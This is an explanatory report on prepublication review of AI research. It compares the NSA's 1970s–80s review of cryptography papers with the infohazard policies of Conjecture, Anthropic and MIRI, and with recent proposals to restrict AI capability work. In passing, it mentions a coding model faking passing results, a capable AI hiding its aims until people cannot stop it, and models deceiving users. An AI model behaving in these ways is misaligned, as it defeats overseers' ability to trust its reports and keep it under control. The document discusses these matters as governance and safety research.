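# Designing publication review criteria that restrict AI capability advances without suppressing safety research

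## What a review of AI papers would have to decide

In prepublication review, a body examines a research paper before it appears and can request or order changes, delay or suppression. The US National Security Agency once reviewed cryptography papers this way, and some proposals to slow artificial intelligence (AI) development would do the same with papers that make AI systems more capable. The reviewers would have to let through safety research, meaning alignment, interpretability and evaluation work intended to reduce the risks of AI systems. This is hard because a single paper can contain both safety research and capability advances.

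Suppose a reviewer receives a paper on a method that makes a language model follow instructions better. The reviewer could call it safety work, because nobody can control a model that ignores its instructions, or a capability advance, because a model that reliably does what users ask is a more useful product. It could also be both. *Position* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026), a paper on the meanings of "alignment", cites a similar real case, the 2022 paper in which OpenAI presented InstructGPT, a model trained to follow instructions. OpenAI counted untruthful, toxic and merely unhelpful answers alike as failures of alignment.

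The decision turns on a few terms:

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Capability advance | A result that lets developers build more generally able AI systems, or equally able ones at lower cost | A new training method reaches the same test scores with half the computing power. |
| Alignment | Research on making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend | A team trains a coding model to admit failure where it used to fake a passing result. |
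| Interpretability | Research on how a trained model computes its outputs internally | Researchers trace the steps inside a model that lead it to the sum of two numbers. |
| Evaluation | Testing what a model can do, or tends to do, including dangerous abilities | Testers measure how often a model manages to break into a practice network. |
| False positive | A paper that the body stops or delays and should have let through | A reviewer holds back the study of addition for a year over one remark about faster designs. |
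| False negative | A paper that the body clears and should have stopped | A reviewer clears the cheaper training method because its title contains the word "alignment". |

If the instruction-following paper was meant only to make a model safer, the model's extra usefulness is a capability externality, which is unintended help that a safety paper gives to people building more capable systems.

### Which alignment?

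Researchers disagree about the definition of alignment used in the table. Jha and colleagues separate three ideas of alignment. Under "Task Reliability", a system is aligned if it does what people want, so aligning it means making it better at its tasks. A reviewer who adopts this definition can't tell alignment from capability, because any improvement at a task people want done counts as both. Under "Social Judiciousness", which considers the system in its setting, outputs that create or worsen bad social trends are misaligned. "Takeover Avoidance" is about what a very capable future system would try to bring about, and whether it might hide its aims until people can no longer stop it.

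The same paper can pass review under one idea of safety and fail under another. Work that reduces a model's false statements makes the model more reliable and may lead it to spread less misinformation. Jha and colleagues point out that people worried about AI takeover may object to the same work because it makes the system more competent.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, use a narrower definition, under which a system is aligned if it *tries* to do what its designers or users want. This helps a reviewer distinguish a model's aims from its skill, but an instruction-following score rises with either, so it is difficult to tell from the score which one improved. They also argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, because an obedient system also obeys people with bad intentions. Their argument mainly concerns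 hypothetical systems superior to humans at nearly all mental work, but it counts against any rule that clears a paper simply because it is about alignment.

The disagreement also follows the boundaries between research communities. According to Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, safety researchers treat alignment as a problem of control, while ethics researchers treat it as a problem of justice. Official usage is broader still. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Casper and Mindermann (2026) set out an agenda, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, that covers risk assessment, building reliable systems, control after deployment and society's resilience to failures. They write that progress on the reliability and security of AI agents (systems that act on their own in other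 software) is "as much an enabler of innovation as a safeguard". A review body that based its definition of safety on this agenda would have to clear much work that also helps companies sell agents.

### Why anyone would review papers

Most plans to restrain AI begin with computing power, because chips are easier to track than ideas. The governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) takes this approach in its *Summary* of a draft international agreement, published in November 2025. NVIDIA designs most AI chips, TSMC makes them, and only ASML builds the machines that TSMC needs, so inspectors would have few places to watch. But better algorithms reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability, so MIRI also proposes restricting some research.

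MIRI's draft would prohibit any training run of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Suppose a model takes 10²⁵ operations to train by present methods, ten times the limit. A published method that cuts the requirement twentyfold would bring the run down to 5 × 10²³ without any extra chips. Inspectors would still monitor the run, since monitoring starts at 10²², but the ban would no longer apply. The agency in charge could respond by lowering the limit, but doing so repeatedly would be burdensome, because the draft already covers clusters of 16 or more top-end chips, roughly what a well-funded university laboratory owns. Anyone can copy the method after publication, so a restriction could work only before then.

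There is serious doubt about how much a review of papers would achieve. In a discussion under the forum post *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?*, one commenter wrote that the leading laboratories rarely share research that improves their best models, while another had expected to see at least the successful results after six months or so. If the first commenter is right, outside reviewers never see the most powerful algorithms, and the burden of review falls on universities. That is one person's impression, though, and it fits some countries better than others. Chinese developers have deliberately been open, and ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) credits the worldwide adoption of their models partly to the publication of the models' weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and architectures. Public papers and releases therefore still contain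 capability advances, but a review of papers would cover only some of the algorithmic ones.

### Who could do the reviewing

A government agency would have the strongest powers. It could make submission compulsory, order cuts or forbid publication, and punish those who disobey. Governments can already move quickly against models. Masnick reported in Techdirt in June 2026 that Anthropic shut down access to its new Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models after the Trump administration put export controls on them. Papers would be harder to restrict in the United States, because the First Amendment protects speech and a written paper is much more clearly speech than model weights are. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, finds it unclear whether weights are speech, but still wants First Amendment protections in any regime that licenses them.

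An international agency would depend on its member states. In MIRI's draft, a technical body with staff from each signatory would monitor and review some research and list other research as prohibited. National agencies would handle enforcement.

A conference or journal has weaker powers. It can reject a paper, or accept it on condition that the authors remove something, but it cannot stop them from posting the paper elsewhere. Roytburg and Miller note that many authors already put their work on a public preprint server while they wait for a conference's decision.

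A laboratory controls only its own staff and contractors, but it controls them almost completely. It can withhold a paper permanently or stop the research before anyone writes a paper. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, did the latter when he told researchers to stop using the company's AI on mathematical problems that might break cryptography, according to The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math*.

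Contracts can extend a laboratory's control to outside safety researchers. In October 2026, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cited two unnamed people who said that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators publish, out of concern for trade secrets. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all of its discussions and that evaluators it had worked with before decide for themselves what to publish, but it reserved the right to approve reports from new firms. OpenAI said that it redacts confidential information but does not seek approval over full texts. This is prepublication review of evaluation work for commercial reasons, and a public body would have to consider that motive before leaving such review to companies.

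### The position in late 2026

For now, AI laboratories do most of the reviewing, each checking its own papers by its own rules. MIRI, a private organisation, has drafted an example of an agreement banning some research outright that states might sign. Political pressure for restraint has grown. Scientists have repeatedly signed open letters, and in 2026 executives and employees of AI companies also called for a slower pace.

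News coverage from October to early December 2026 shows no law, and no official proposal, that would require prepublication review of AI papers. (Whether older secrecy and classification law could already reach some of them is a separate question.) The American proposals of the period concern models:

- US senators were negotiating a bill that would give the government power to block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.
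- Anthropic's own draft bill would let the government block a model that imminently risks killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. Bloomberg's *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers* adds that companies would have to share their test findings with the public, so on evaluation the bill pushes towards publication.
- The Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act*, which the campaign group put forward on 4 December, would require independent testing before use and ban the most dangerous systems.

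The export rule that the US Commerce Department introduced on 19 November covers chips and remote access to data centres (Dechert, *New AI Export Controls*, 2026). The administration also has a framework for models, which Conner calls a de facto licensing system (*The Many Open Questions*, 2026). The government had not released the framework's text by mid-October.

China has come closest to controlling research findings. On 16 October two ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's list of banned and restricted exports. ChinaTalk reports that, for the largest or highest-ranked models, the draft covers weights as well as architecture design and training optimisation methods, which are the main content of capabilities papers. Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* and The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over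 key tech* both report that the controls would exempt technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers.

Because of the word "already", the exemption protects a method after publication, but it is less clear what happens when a company first discloses one. Open-source releases would get automatic licences. Exporters have had to register transfers of the listed technologies since 16 October, and ChinaTalk thinks the form's question about exports without a contract may refer to open-sourcing. The list itself was still a draft on 17 November, when the Beijing law firm JT&N published its analysis, *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026).

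### How much of AI research is safety research

Safety research is commonly put at 2% of all AI papers, which gives some idea of how much work a clumsy review could damage. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* (April 2024) attributes the figure to Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), and DailyAI's *Just 2% of AI research is looking at safety* (2024) says it covers 2017 to 2022. ETO's *How we define AI safety tools* explains that the group had to write its own definition of the field because there was no accepted standard.

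Later counts cover the big conferences and use language models to sort papers. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* used a model to sort every paper accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS by its title and abstract. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, did much the same for ten conferences, and describes the definitions given to the model as the study's main design decision. Roytburg and Miller first searched for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then used a model to check the matches. *Brainrot* (2026) uses a broader definition of safety, under which "information hazards" are the largest topic.

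| Count | Papers covered | Safety share |
|---|---|---|
| ETO, as Semafor reported it | AI research, 2017–2022 | about 2% |
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* | 55,794 at three conferences, 2019–2026 | 0.3% in 2019, 6.1% in 2025, 8.3% in 2026 |
| Silva | 69,290 at ten conferences, 2020–2025 | 0.5% in 2020, 6.4% in 2025 |
| Roytburg and Miller | 102,329 at twelve conferences, 2020–2025 | 2.8% over the period, leaving out papers that mix safety and ethics |
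| *Brainrot* | ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS and the ACL conferences | about 9% in 2022, about 12% in 2025 |

An estimate that safety papers make up 2% or less of the total was about right for the large conferences until 2023 but is now far too low. The two counts with the most similar methods nearly agree on 2025, which is reassuring, although both relied on a model to classify abstracts. They also miss workshop papers, preprints and blog posts, where much safety work appears. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), "safety and reliability" accounts for 255 of 1,272 corporate papers on generative AI (20%) and 438 of 3,140 academic ones (14%). One possible reason for the higher corporate share is that companies publish safety findings more readily than capability findings.

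None of these figures measures the base rate, the share of all submitted papers that warrant restriction. The sorters put every paper that is not about safety, ethics or reliability into one leftover class, so a paper on spotting crop disease in photographs would be grouped with one on a cheaper way to train a frontier model. A review body that treated that whole class as capability advances would have stopped about eleven in twelve of the papers accepted at ICLR and ICML in 2026.

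## How the NSA reviewed cryptography papers

The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign governments' codes and protects the American government's own, had a near-monopoly on cryptography until about 1970, according to *A History of U.S. Communications Security* (Boak, 1981), a set of then-secret lectures for new NSA staff. When American universities began to publish research on ciphers in the late 1970s, the agency looked for a way to read the papers before publication.

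Two developments ended it. Businesses, especially banks, had begun to send data between computers and needed to protect it. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie, Martin Hellman and Ralph Merkle proposed public-key cryptography, which lets people exchange secret messages without first sharing a key. A year later Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT found a practical method, RSA. The receiver chooses two large prime numbers, keeps them secret and publishes their product. Anyone can use the product to encrypt a message, but decrypting it requires the primes. A computer could multiply two fifty-digit primes almost instantly, but no method known at the time could feasibly recover them from the product.

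### A letter, two patents and two grants

In 1977 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) had scheduled a symposium with several papers on the new ciphers. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) describes a letter the IEEE received before the event. Joseph Meyer, an IEEE member, warned that the authors and the institute might face prosecution under the Arms Export Control Act, because the law treated military cryptography as a munition. Meyer gave only his home address but turned out to work for the NSA. The agency denied any part in the letter, and a Senate committee found that he had acted on his own.

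In the 1983 article *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency*, the computer scientist Landau reports that Rivest stopped mailing copies of his paper on the advice of MIT's lawyers. Faculty advisers presented some graduate students' papers so that the universities would back the presenters in court. The symposium went ahead, and the government took no action. Suppression would have been difficult anyway, since Martin Gardner had described RSA in *Scientific American* in August 1977.

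Patent law gave the government more power. In October 1977 the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied for a patent on an encryption device invented by George Davida, a computer scientist there. Six months later the Patent Office forbade him to disclose its principles to anyone except federal agents, under threat of a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. The office gave no reason, no end date and no way to appeal. Landau writes in *Zero Knowledge and the Department of Defense* (1988) that the NSA had requested the order. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler that they planned to sell. Both cases caused an uproar in the press. Officials blamed Davida's order on a "bureaucratic snafu", and the government lifted it in June 1978. It lifted the engineers' order that October.

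*The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), a report by the House Committee on Government Operations, shows that there were few checks on secrecy orders. An agency head only had to believe that disclosure would harm national security. The Patent Office could not challenge that opinion, no court had ever reviewed whether an order was appropriate, and the defence agencies had delegated the decision far down their ranks.

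Research grants were another means of control. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds basic research at American universities, had agreed in 1977 to let the NSA comment on cryptography proposals, but would not accept objections without reasons. In the summer of 1980 the NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, wrote that openly publishing the likely results of Adleman's and Rivest's proposals would seriously harm national security. He suggested that both men seek NSA funding instead. Landau explains that this worried researchers because an agency that paid for the work might also classify it.

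The NSF funded both men in the end. Adleman's award required him to show the foundation any potentially classifiable results and wait up to 60 days before publishing. MIT objected to the same wording for Rivest and negotiated a change. It pointed out that it already routinely sent its cryptography papers to the NSA when it sent them to other experts for comment.

### What the NSA feared

Wallerstein lists three ways in which the government thought open publication could do harm. Each kind of paper also has an ordinary civilian use:

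| What the NSA feared | Paper that could cause it | Civilian use of the same paper |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign governments would gain ciphers that the NSA could not break. | A design for a stronger cipher | A bank protects its transfers. |
| Foreign governments would learn that their own ciphers were weak. | An attack on a widely used type of cipher | Companies that use the cipher replace it. |
| Foreign governments would learn how to attack American ciphers. | An attack on a cipher like those the US government uses | American designers repair the fault. |

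The NSA feared that papers on cipher design would lead to unbreakable foreign ciphers, and that papers on cryptanalysis, the study of how to break ciphers, would expose weaknesses. Either kind of paper could hurt the agency because it both protected American communications and intercepted foreign ones. Reviewers therefore could not safely clear all "defensive" papers on design and hold back only "offensive" ones on code-breaking. A stronger cipher could protect an American bank but also keep the NSA from reading a foreign ministry's messages.

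According to Boak, the consensus inside the NSA was that academics, especially those working on cryptanalysis, would educate the countries whose messages it was intercepting, leading them to improve their ciphers. He thought it possible but less likely that someone would publish an attack on an American system. He also admitted a "real difficulty" in separating cryptographic mathematics from other mathematics, especially in the study of how many steps a computer needs to solve a problem. For example, a faster way to factor large numbers would be both a result in pure number theory and an attack on RSA, and Landau asked whether the NSA meant to suppress research on factoring.

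The agency was more anxious because cipher machines stayed in use for so long. In 1982 some dated from shortly after the Second World War, and the NSA was working on machines meant to serve until 2030. One paper could shorten the life of equipment that was already decades old.

*Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* (Pierce, 1984) suggests that the NSA had a further, unspoken worry that private citizens and companies would adopt codes that even it could not read. The agency later denied having any role in limiting cryptography inside the United States. In written answers to a reporter, which *The NSA Papers* (Abernathy, 1992) made public, it said only that secure cryptography widely available abroad clearly affected national security.

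### The secret behind the Data Encryption Standard

The history of the Data Encryption Standard (DES) shows how closely cipher design and attack are connected. A team at IBM developed DES around 1974, with advice from the NSA, and the government adopted it as a national standard in 1977. DES scrambles a message in 16 rounds using fixed substitution tables called S-boxes. The whole algorithm was public but the design criteria were secret (Vaudenay and De Meyer, 2016), so outsiders did not know why the designers had chosen the numbers in the S-boxes. Some academics suspected that the NSA had hidden a weakness in the tables.

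In 1990 Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published a new attack, differential cryptanalysis. The attacker chooses many pairs of messages that differ in a particular way, gets them encrypted, and records how the encrypted versions differ. Differences that appear more often than chance would produce reveal information about the key. Their paper, *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems*, describes how the attack broke versions of DES with up to eight rounds in a few minutes on a personal computer. For versions with up to 15 rounds, it was faster than trying every key.

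The full cipher held up much better because it had contained safeguards against differential cryptanalysis from the beginning, as the IBM cryptographer Coppersmith showed in 1994 in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*. With these safeguards, an attacker would need to get the victim to encrypt more than 10¹⁵ bytes (1,000 terabytes) of text that the attacker had chosen.

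The designers could hardly have published their criteria without revealing the attack. If one criterion had said "Choose tables in which no difference between inputs leads too often to the same difference between outputs", a competent reader would soon have asked what happens to ciphers whose tables break this rule. This is the most likely reason for the secrecy, and it agrees with Boak's remark that the NSA was "not interested in educating the world at large in the best we can do". A paper on the design of DES would have done everything the NSA feared. It would have helped foreign designers build stronger ciphers, shown them which of their existing ones were weak, and shown how to attack any American cipher that lacked the safeguards.

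Secrecy kept the attack out of the open literature for about sixteen years, but it also caused public distrust. The NSA's influence had both helped and harmed the cipher's security. The National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) finds that some of the agency's suggestions appear to have strengthened DES against differential cryptanalysis. It also finds that shortening the key from 128 bits in IBM's original version to 56 clearly weakened the cipher. The NSA had pressed for only 48 bits, according to the encyclopedia article *Data Encryption Standard*. Outsiders could not see the criteria, so they could not tell a helpful change from a harmful one. Authors face the same problem when a reviewer asks for a deletion and cannot say why.

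### The voluntary scheme

In 1979 Inman said publicly that open research on cryptography could damage national security and called for talks with universities. The American Council on Education, an association of universities and colleges, responded by setting up the Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel.

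The NSA proposed a law that, according to Pierce, would have made it a crime to publish certain cryptographic information without a licence. The law was to cover material "likely to have a discernible adverse impact on the national security". The group rejected compulsion, partly because its members had no security clearances and felt they could not judge how much secrecy the agency really needed. They also expected researchers to cooperate more readily with a voluntary system. Existing law was a doubtful basis for compulsion, because the Justice Department had concluded in an internal memorandum in 1978 that using the arms export rules to stop scientists from disclosing cryptographic ideas was unconstitutional.

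Early in 1981 the group recommended a two-year trial, which was to work as follows:

1. The NSA consults the technical societies and decides which areas of research it wants to see.
2. An author working in one of those areas sends the manuscript to the NSA and to a journal at the same time.
3. The NSA returns it promptly with any changes, deletions or delays that it proposes, explained "to the extent feasible".
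4. An author who disagrees can ask a committee of five to look at the case.
5. The author and the journal decide for themselves whether to comply.

The scheme thus defined its coverage by subject, so authors did not have to judge how dangerous their own papers were. They could not have judged this, because it depended on which ciphers the NSA could read, and the agency could not disclose that. Boak explains that the NSA would not say whether it could break DES, because a "no" would reveal an upper limit on its abilities and a "yes" would reveal a lower limit. A detailed list of sensitive topics, or a full explanation of a deletion, would have carried a similar risk.

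Vague coverage also has a drawback, though. Voluntary censorship had a mixed history in the United States, and the successful case that Pierce cites had narrow rules. During the Second World War, the Office of Censorship issued a short code naming the types of military information to leave out, and the press generally complied. A First World War scheme had largely failed because publications outside it printed the censored material.

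The Association for Computing Machinery encouraged authors to send their papers to the NSA but did not ask whether they had. The American Mathematical Society passed on the agency's requests without endorsing them. The arrangement still involved pressure, since Inman had warned that the NSA might turn to Congress if the two sides could not agree.

### How the scheme performed

By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers and found national security problems in two of them. Wallerstein writes that both cases ended to everyone's satisfaction. Landau counts 35 papers over the same period and also reports two in which the agency suggested changes. In 1988 Landau reported that the total had passed 500. By then the NSA no longer gave exact figures and said only that it had asked for changes in "a small number". At least one researcher had dropped a publication at the agency's request. In 1996 the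 National Research Council found the procedure still in effect, with few requests for changes and no apparent long-term chilling effect on academic research.

Pierce judged the scheme a failure, and quoted a 1982 book that said researchers had "all but officially ignored" it. The early numbers don't support such a harsh verdict. Cryptographers were publishing fewer than 100 papers a year, so 46 submissions in under two years would be roughly a quarter of the field's output or more. The later total works out at about 70 papers a year, which suggests that researchers made a habit of sending papers to the agency. But the field was growing, and nobody seems to have counted the papers that authors kept to themselves.

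The 4% objection rate is hard to interpret because it covers only papers that researchers chose to submit to the NSA, so it isn't the base rate for cryptography as a whole. Researchers may have held back the most sensitive papers. The agency also had a motive to object rarely because, as Landau points out, it is much easier to follow the competition "if they send you their papers".

At least one paper appeared against the agency's reported wishes. Merkle, by then at Xerox, had written a paper on a new set of encryption functions, and the company would not let him submit it to a journal. In 1989 John Gilmore, a programmer, got a copy from one of the colleagues Merkle had asked for comments and released it on an internet discussion group. *Merkle's "A Software Encryption Function" now published and available* (Gilmore, 1989) says that a division of Xerox sold a great deal to the NSA, which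 had threatened to take its business elsewhere. Others disputed parts of this. According to an August 1989 news report, *Paper on Codes Is Sent Despite U.S. Objections*, Xerox officials said that the agency had asked them not to publish, while the agency had no record of reviewing the paper. Xerox had given the paper to the government to get an export licence for a program, so the request may have had little to do with the study group's scheme.

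### Objections from both sides

Davida was the only member of the study group to vote against its report. He argued that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to real systems. He also feared that a voluntary system would be the first step to a compulsory one, and that the NSA would use the group's report to argue for controls. He thought withholding results would damage the direction and quality of research, and that the agency should do its job "in the old-fashioned way: stay ahead of others".

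He argued more broadly that secrecy could make the country less safe. Companies, banks and civilian departments sent most of their messages unprotected, and they needed good ciphers that outside experts had tested. Landau cites Soviet buyers who obtained record amounts of American grain in 1972–73 with the help of intercepted telephone calls to the Department of Agriculture. In June 1981, The Christian Science Monitor's *A 'threat' to free research* reported that an NSF committee considered the proposed review a serious threat to the foundation's purpose. In July, an NSF advisory panel sided with Davida and called the review "unnecessary, unprecedented, and likely to cause damage" to American research.

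The government's own experts acknowledged that encryption developed outside the NSA could improve security. Wallerstein, summarising official concerns, writes that foreign agents might cause economic chaos by tampering with electronic data, that strong civilian encryption would be one defence, and that too much secrecy in research could therefore harm national security. Boak told his NSA trainees that most military voice communications, and almost all other government voice communications, were still unsecured. He thought commercial equipment might produce a net gain even if it was weaker than the agency's own. A review body for AI would face a similar trade-off, because the people who defend against misuse of AI systems also learn from published papers.

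The NSA found the scheme too weak. It disliked the precedent and objected to journals reviewing a paper while its own staff were still reading it, because other people would already have copies. Merkle's paper later became public in much this way, through a colleague who had received a copy for comment. The agency worried most about a "blockbuster", a paper that reported a radical breakthrough and got past review. The 4% rate is not reassuring, because one such paper could do more damage than all the others together. The NSA expected the danger to grow as more researchers entered the field.

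Differential cryptanalysis was arguably a major breakthrough, and Biham and Shamir developed it at the Weizmann Institute in Israel. Under a voluntary American scheme, the NSA could at most have asked them to withhold it.

### Would the same conditions hold for AI?

Wallerstein was writing for a National Academies panel led by Dale Corson, which drew up its own criteria for restricting research. He left open whether the cryptography scheme would suit other fields, but wrote that anyone applying it elsewhere would have to consider several conditions specific to cryptography.

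Open cryptography then had only a few dozen researchers. Most were working colleagues, and the NSA's director could telephone Adleman himself. Persuasion works in a group of that size because everyone soon knows who has ignored a request. The AI field is far larger. The 2026 Singapore Consensus on safety research alone had more contributors than open cryptography had researchers then. Reviewers of AI papers would mostly deal with strangers, many of them abroad, so they would have to rely on written rules instead of the goodwill available to the NSA.

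The NSA reviewed fewer than 100 papers a year, so a handful of specialists could read them all. The twelve AI conferences that Roytburg and Miller counted together published about 17,000 a year on average, excluding preprints and company reports. If reviewers objected to 4% of those, they would have nearly 700 cases a year to negotiate, compared with two in the first period of the NSA's scheme. A review body could reduce the load by covering only certain topics, such as training methods for large models, but it would then depend on authors or an automatic filter to identify the relevant papers.

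The NSA had the expertise to review cryptography papers. It used cryptography every day and was ahead of the universities in at least some areas. It also knew which American machines and foreign ciphers a result might affect, and could check the result against them. A 1987 case shows what can happen without such knowledge. The Army had the Patent Office impose a secrecy order on an identification method by Shamir and two Israeli colleagues, who had already presented it at conferences in several countries. Landau reports that the government withdrew the order within two days after American computer scientists and a reporter called the NSA, and that Shamir credited the agency with helping behind the scenes.

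No public body has a lead in AI comparable to the NSA's in cryptography. The companies that build advanced models hold much of the best knowledge about training them, and they have commercial reasons to want a rival's paper stopped. The harm is also harder to locate, because a cheaper training method doesn't endanger any particular machine, and its effect depends on who adopts it and what they build.

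Only two papers were a problem, so the NSA could negotiate over them without holding up the field. Other officials took a broader view of what was sensitive. Pierce notes that in August 1982 several federal departments threatened export penalties to force more than 100 unclassified papers out of an optical engineering symposium in San Diego. For AI, the number of problem papers depends mainly on how reviewers define a capability advance. If the definition covers every result that makes a model somewhat more able or cheaper to train, it will include a large part of ordinary machine learning research, where better scores and lower costs are among the usual goals. Only a much higher threshold, such as a large saving in the cost of training the most capable models, could bring the number close to the NSA's.

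## How AI laboratories decide what to withhold

Researchers inside an AI laboratory know its unpublished work far better than a public reviewer could, and several laboratories use that knowledge to decide which findings to withhold. Conjecture, a for-profit alignment research company in London, has published most of its rules for doing this. Its *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) sets out how staff should handle infohazards, which are findings whose spread could do harm.

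### The harm that Conjecture wanted to prevent

Conjecture's policy covers only information that could speed up the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most kinds of mental work about as well as people, and not information that would merely embarrass the company. Conjecture expected some of its own staff to discover capability advances, because alignment research can also reveal ways to make models more capable.

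Conjecture's staff must not leak code or techniques that train neural networks faster, or specific theories that lead to such techniques. They must also keep secret that Conjecture uses, or would like to use, a published technique for faster training, because disclosing this would draw attention to the technique. A review body that adopted this rule would have to read a paper's methods as closely as its results, because a respected laboratory's choice of technique acts as a recommendation.

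Conjecture also restricts information inside the company, because the chance of a leak grows with the number of people who know a secret. If each of 30 people has a 99% chance of keeping every secret, the chance that all 30 do so is 0.99³⁰, or 74%. At 95% each it falls to 21%, and at 90% to 4%. The calculation assumes that people leak independently. It also applies to reviewers, since anyone who reads a withheld paper could leak it.

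### Labels, lists and a coordinator

Every project at Conjecture gets one of three labels:

| Label | Who may know | Who must agree before more people can know |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | Named individuals, inside or outside the company | Every project member and the coordinator must agree to make it private. |
| Private | Members of certain groups, such as Conjecture's staff or another safety organisation | Every project member must agree to make it public, and so must a strong majority of trusted outsiders. |
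| Public | Anyone | Nobody, though staff should still use discretion. |

Conjecture applies secrecy labels to whole projects where it can, because people can keep track of a few secret projects more easily than a hundred secret ideas. But this also hides the harmless results of secret projects.

Each secret or private project has an access document, which lists who knows about it and which details they may share more widely. A coordinator has access to all the projects. Conjecture gave this job to its chief executive, Leahy, and named three colleagues to succeed him in turn.

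At Conjecture, anyone can ask for a new project to be secret, and Leahy has to justify any refusal. A project that could conceivably advance capabilities should start out secret. A staff member who wants to make a public project secret has to persuade Leahy and usually the project lead, and should do so quietly, because trying to hide something may attract more readers. Conjecture suggested four well-known alignment researchers, including Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI, as possible trusted outsiders, but had not yet confirmed any of them.

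### One finding under Conjecture's rules

Suppose three Conjecture researchers are studying how a language model keeps track of people's names in a long text. They find that a few of its components do nearly all of the work. One of the three suspects that a model with these components built in from the start would train faster. Under the policy, the case would go roughly like this:

1. The researcher takes the idea to the project lead or Leahy before mentioning it to anyone else. The policy's advice in doubtful cases is to assume that there is a risk and start a separate secret project to investigate.
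2. Leahy and the project lead discuss what the project covers, what already exists in writing, who knows and should know about it, and which label it needs. They choose "secret".
3. The team draws up an access document with four names, Leahy's included, and moves its notes and code to a restricted folder. All four agree that they may tell colleagues "We are studying how models handle names".
4. The team wants a fourth researcher to run the experiment. If any member objects, Leahy decides. He can also veto a choice that all the members support.
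5. The researchers train a model with the components built in. If it learns no faster, they can begin to loosen the label. If it learns a fifth faster, they have a technique of exactly the kind that the policy tells them to hide.

If the technique works, the team may want to publish the observation about names and leave out the faster training. But the policy also covers theories that lead to faster training, which now include the observation, so safety researchers elsewhere would not learn how models track names. Leahy and the project lead don't have to discuss the benefit to those researchers when they choose a label. The advice attached to the policy is more lenient, and lets staff talk openly about an idea that helps alignment if a capability gain is very unlikely.

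One person can start the secrecy, but every member must agree to end it. If four members each had an independent 90% chance of agreeing to publish, all four would agree 66% of the time. With ten members, the figure would be 35%. The policy sets no deadline for the decision and gives members no way to appeal a single colleague's veto.

Conjecture chose to err towards secrecy because it thought a leak could be catastrophic and knew that nobody could reverse one. A company can accept a rule that hampers its own work, but a public body with the same rule would hamper other people's work.

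The policy also made Conjecture harder to assess. In late 2022 the company moved from interpretability to a plan for building AI systems that reason in humanlike steps, and withheld some details as infohazards. Outside critics complained in 2023 that they could not tell whether the plan was promising.

### Anthropic's case-by-case review

Anthropic has disclosed much less about its rules. Chris Olah, one of its founders, outlined them in 2023 in reply to a question online. Anthropic does not presume that any area of research is safe to publish. For each release, it weighs the expected benefit to safety against the risk of accelerating capabilities, and it sends difficult cases to a formal infohazard review. Olah thought it would be irresponsible to discuss in detail what the company considers safe.

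Researchers at Stanford had just presented Hyena, a model design meant to rival the transformer while using less training compute, and had credited interpretability research with inspiring it. This led someone to ask Chris Olah whether Anthropic should keep more of its interpretability work private. His answer implies that Anthropic would consider whether an interpretability paper could advance capabilities in this way, and might still publish it.

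Under Anthropic's approach, the finding about names could be published if its safety benefit were large enough. But two careful reviewers could easily disagree about how large it is. Both might expect the paper to cut training costs by 2%, but one might think dozens of groups would use it to catch models deceiving their users, and the other that hardly anyone would. Anthropic has not publicly explained how it would weigh cheaper training against a better way to detect deception.

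Case-by-case review also takes experts' time. An outside observer counted only about five safety papers from Anthropic in 2024, despite its large safety team, and suspected the company was withholding work to protect a commercial advantage. Someone else had heard that Anthropic had too few people with the knowledge and discretion to check papers that were probably fine to publish. Both accounts are second-hand. If the staffing explanation is right, useful papers went unpublished without anyone deciding to withhold them.

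Anthropic has used a fixed category to decide what to withhold in at least one case. In autumn 2026, it agreed to give staff from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access to its systems much like an employee's. Anthropic's staff may share information with them, but not about model architectures, which the company considers especially likely to leak, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Hindustan Times reprint of a Wall Street Journal report. Applying a fixed category is quicker than weighing the benefits of each disclosure, but it also excludes architectural details that an outside safety researcher might need.

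### MIRI's decision not to disclose by default

MIRI restricted its own research before it drafted an agreement that would have states restrict some AI research. In MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018), executive director Nate Soares announced that most results would stay inside the organisation unless somebody explicitly decided to release them, usually because of a specific benefit to safety. Under this policy, the finding about names would have stayed private until someone made a case for releasing it, even if the faster training had failed.

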